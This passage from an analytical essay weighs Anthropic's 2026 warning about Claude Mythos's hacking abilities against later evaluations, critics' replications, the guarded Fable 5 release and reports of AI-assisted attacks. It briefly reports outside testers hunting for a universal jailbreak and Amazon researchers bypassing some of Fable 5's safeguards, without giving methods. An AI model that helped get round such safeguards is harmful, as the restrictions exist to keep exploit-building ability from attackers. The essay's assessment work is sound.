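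The cost figures in the same post are a small example of how to account for hindsight. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. All thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

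Anthropic compared Mythos with its own earlier models and with decades of human review, but it didn't report giving the same code to rival models. It could have run that test in a few days, and the result could have changed how large a leap it claimed. Critics tried the test themselves within days.

### Evidence for the leap

The first independent results came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level. AISI had also built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16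 for Opus 4.6.

The network had no defenders watching it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test also had only ten attempts, so the three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

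In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished the same network in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unbeaten network in three of ten. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) took this to mean that the model had gained new abilities in the month since its launch. But the research group Epoch AI identifies that version as the one Anthropic gave its partners on April 7. If Epoch AI is right, AISI's first test understated the abilities of the model Anthropic was warning about, and the May results are evidence for the April claim.

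Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them measuring how well a model can build exploits. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models could be small. Epoch AI still thought Mythos was much better at building exploits, partly because many of the tests that critics had used to compare the models were too easy to show a difference.

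Two harder academic tests, which didn't exist in April, support the same conclusion. The first used 41 known flaws in the part of Google's browser that runs web pages' code. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos reached the most serious level of control on 21 of them. No other model did so on any of them with the same surrounding software. In the second test, Mythos succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, although the first test's creators checked the results.

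Firefox is the best-documented case of the model's use on real software. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the browser's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. They credited 271 of these to a first round of work with Mythos, and about 37 more to Mythos in other releases. Even the security writer Bruce Schneier, who had described the warning as marketing, called 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

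Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but cautioned that a single such bug usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection. In the logs, its engineers saw the models repeatedly try and fail to get around one of those layers. Mozilla had also built much better software for directing the models. That software and Opus 4.6 had already helped raise monthly fixes to between 60 and 70 in February and March. Both the software and the new model probably made a large difference.

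### What the critics found

The most widely quoted criticism came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the relevant pieces of code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully worked out the harder flaw in OpenBSD.

Fort acknowledged giving the models the right piece of code, often with a hint about what to look for. Finding that piece among hundreds of thousands of files is a large part of the job. After a reader pointed out another problem, Fort ran six of the models three times each on a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs. They had reported one every time in the broken version, so they were only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw when the code was broken.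 Fort also didn't ask the models to build working exploits, the skill in which Mythos stood out most.

Other companies got conflicting results when they tried to repeat the work. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, by a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses), reviews these attempts. The security company Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities, but none found either flaw. AISLE, however, reports in *System Over Model* that a simple program running small models did find the FreeBSD flaw while scanning a whole codebase. A model's success evidently depends a good deal on the software that directs it. AISLE's result supports its claim that cheaper models can do some of this work, but there is little evidence that they can find the harder flaw.

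Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, which billions of devices use to transfer data, reported a more awkward result for Anthropic. In a blog post that appears with *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he described a Mythos report on about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team found that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year. Stenberg concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing", but added that this was only one project and that Mythos might do better elsewhere.

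Mythos's single scan of curl evidently missed most of the vulnerabilities that were left to find. A few weeks after the scan, Stenberg reported twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, a record for the project, after receiving a large number of reports from researchers who mostly use AI. Mythos's defenders argue that there was little left to find because curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, but these later discoveries make that only partly convincing. One scan that somebody else ran for Stenberg doesn't show the best results Mythos can produce. Firefox wasn't a typical case either, since Mozilla put more than 100 people to work on the fixes.

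Epoch AI raised the most important doubt about the discovery figures, which was that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had just given many organisations a great deal of free computing to search for flaws. To tell whether the new model or the extra computing explained the rise, someone would have to run Opus 4.6 and Mythos on the same code with the same software and budget. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain and might lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms.

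If cheap models could already do much of what Mythos did, as AISLE argues, then Anthropic exaggerated how special its product was, but the danger to everyone else's software was greater and more immediate than the company said. The finding weakens the case for withholding Mythos and makes it more important to repair software quickly.

### Who had something to gain

A reputation for frightening ability would help Anthropic sell Mythos, for which it planned to charge customers $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent the model and $125 per million it generated. AISLE sells a competing product, and Semgrep also sells code-scanning tools. According to the penetration tester, Schneier advises AISLE and relied mainly on its tests when he called Mythos hype. Mozilla had early access to the model, and Anthropic's other partners had reasons to stay on good terms with the company.

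These interests matter less where others can check the work. Fort published his prompts and the models' full answers, and a reader found the problem with repaired code by running one of the same models himself. Mozilla published a sample of its bug reports.

Repeated evidence weakened one assessment more than bias did. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, published in April, the computer scientist and author Newport judged the model to be "solid incremental progress". He based this partly on similar findings from Fort and the head of the AI company Hugging Face, but the head of Hugging Face was quoting Fort. Newport also relied on a test in which Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which looks like a modest gain. Epoch AI later estimated that faulty questions limited the highest achievable score to about 95% or less, so a model near the top had little room left to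 show what it could do.

### The June release

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it called a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use. The critic Gary Marcus thought the release exposed the company's strategy, which he described in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "Scare, hype, release". He pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April announcement, and that some of the people behind the announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had also written OpenAI's post about GPT-2.

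The public didn't get the abilities Anthropic had warned about. According to Anthropic, separate programs monitor requests to Fable 5 and pass those about hacking to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Only approved organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking restrictions. Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes the release accurately. The release also followed the plan Anthropic had published in April, which made wider access depend on better safeguards.

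The release reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* barely strengthens Marcus's suspicion by itself. In less than three months, Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. A company under commercial pressure might have exaggerated the danger in April or the strength of its safeguards in June, but a sincere company would also have released a guarded version as soon as it could. Internal records showing that the safeguards were ready in April would support Marcus much more strongly, as would a decision to sell the unguarded model to any customer. In October, when Anthropic introduced a system with three levels, it still required security professionals to apply for fuller access.

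The June announcement also contained an assurance of safety, which needs its own evidence. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would unlock all forbidden behaviour, and had failed to find one. It disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. If testers find such tricks at a steady rate, a thousand hours without one is still consistent with a rate of about one every 330 hours, and criminals as a group have far more hours than that. Anthropic admitted that no safeguards were likely to be perfect, which makes its assurance more defensible than an unqualified claim of safety.

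On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find. If so, the bypass didn't give access to the dangerous abilities, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. The safeguards had improved enough to make a guarded release defensible, though Anthropic needed to repair them within weeks.

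### The record of attacks

Anthropic forecast that AI would make attacks more frequent and more destructive, but the first six months of evidence looked unfavorable to that forecast. The main entries in the public record are below, with the dates they were reported.

- June 2026: the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence within months.
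- September 22: Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote for the news site The Record that software makers had issued repairs at record rates since then, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.
- November 3: the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. As Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, experts still hadn't seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the number being found.
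- November 24: NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).
- December: the agency went further in the title of NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The November entries seem to contradict each other, since NCSC dated the rise to a period in which experts had seen no matching increase. Delay may explain part of this, because victims need time to discover an attack and investigators need time to connect it to AI. The entries also measure different things, since attackers can use AI in many more attacks while still exploiting flaws far more slowly than software makers find them. Some AI-assisted attacks may also have replaced ones the same people would have carried out by hand. In November, NCSC gave no figures showing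 how much the total number of attacks had grown.

NCSC attributed the rise largely to freely available programs that direct AI agents through an attack, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Security teams first developed these programs to test their own defences. One called Artex was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it. Attackers with these tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and spent less than those without them. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

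This is good evidence that AI was making attacks more frequent, as Anthropic had said it could. There is much less support for the more specific danger behind the April announcement, that attackers would use AI to discover unknown flaws and build exploits for them. NCSC's examples include a forgotten password-like key and an unprotected connection between programs, which attackers could use without Mythos's special capabilities. Known flaws can still do great harm. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in June, says that a large share of real damage comes from flaws with a published fix that some users haven't installed. But that is a different danger from the one that most alarmed people in April, and a supporter of Anthropic's warning shouldn't treat the autumn attacks as confirming both.

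### Did withholding Mythos matter?

Anthropic estimated that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year. If open access to Mythos had added 10% to that cost for the two months before the guarded version came out, the loss would have been about $8.3 billion. A restriction that prevented half of that loss and cost $400 million in free use and lost business would have been worth imposing if the probability of the loss was above about 10%. If attackers could have done most of the same damage with other models, so that the restriction prevented only a tenth of the loss, the probability would have had to be above about 48%.

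Whether the decision was justified therefore depends heavily on what else attackers could use. Cheaper models could at least partly replace Mythos for finding flaws, but the results that Cheng and colleagues reported in May were mixed for building exploits. No other model came close to Mythos at exploiting flaws in Google's browser. However, one other model could also often exploit the core of the Linux operating system, and in a test of simulated cryptocurrency thefts the runner-up took about $20 million, compared with $35 million for Mythos. Anthropic knew in April that its new model had produced 181 exploits, compared with two from the old one. It could widen access later but couldn't undo the damage from attacks in the meantime. On that evidence, a restriction of a few months was reasonable. Wiblin thinks that wide access with very strict safeguards would probably have been fine. That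 is a fair criticism of the details, although Anthropic hadn't yet tried out those safeguards on the public.

The autumn attacks can't settle the matter. A critic can say that attackers managed well with cheap open models, so keeping Mythos from them achieved little. A supporter can answer that they would have done far more damage with Mythos, and that repairs made since April had already fixed many flaws. Investigators could test the claim about repairs by checking whether attackers tried to use flaws that Anthropic's partners had found and fixed. If they often did, and succeeded only against systems without the repairs, the head start prevented real harm. If attackers never came across those flaws, repairing them made less difference than one would expect from the numbers.

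### The same warning judged in June, September and December

Somebody who judged the warning by events alone would have reached a different answer each time.

| | June | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI-assisted attacks clearly increased? | Not visibly. | Still not in proportion to the flaws found. | Yes, according to NCSC. |
| Tempting verdict | Anthropic released the model after all, so the danger was hype. | Defenders fixed the software and the disaster never came. | Anthropic was right all along. |
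| Was Mythos a leap? | Yes in building exploits, uncertain in finding flaws. | The same. | The same. |
| Did withholding it prevent harm? | Unknown. | Unknown. | Unknown, though many attackers did without it. |
| Was the warning justified on April 7? | Mostly. | Mostly. | Mostly. |

The second row should have changed much less than it did. As Wiblin had already pointed out, a lack of visible disasters was weak evidence, since attacks can come late or stay hidden. An evaluator should have lowered the odds of the forecast a little in September. In November, the evaluator should have raised them by a larger amount, because a national agency reporting a rise is stronger evidence than a few quiet months.

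The last row is based on the evidence Anthropic had on April 7. It had measured a very large improvement in building exploits, and it knew from its own investigations, such as the espionage case of 2025, that attackers wanted this kind of help. Its forecast that the consequences could be severe was justified as a statement of what was possible, and had much better support than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. But Anthropic hadn't shown that a shortage of unknown flaws was holding most attackers back, and it stated the number of serious flaws more confidently than its reviews supported. Both faults were present in June and remained in December, when events seemed to favor the company.

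New facts about April could still change that row. If the documents behind the hashes turned out to describe trivial bugs, or if full reviews showed that the 198 checked reports were much better than the rest, Anthropic would have had less evidence in April than it appeared to have. If most of the thousands of flaws proved to be as severe as the model had rated them, the company's extrapolation would look sounder, but it would still have been an extrapolation when Anthropic made it.
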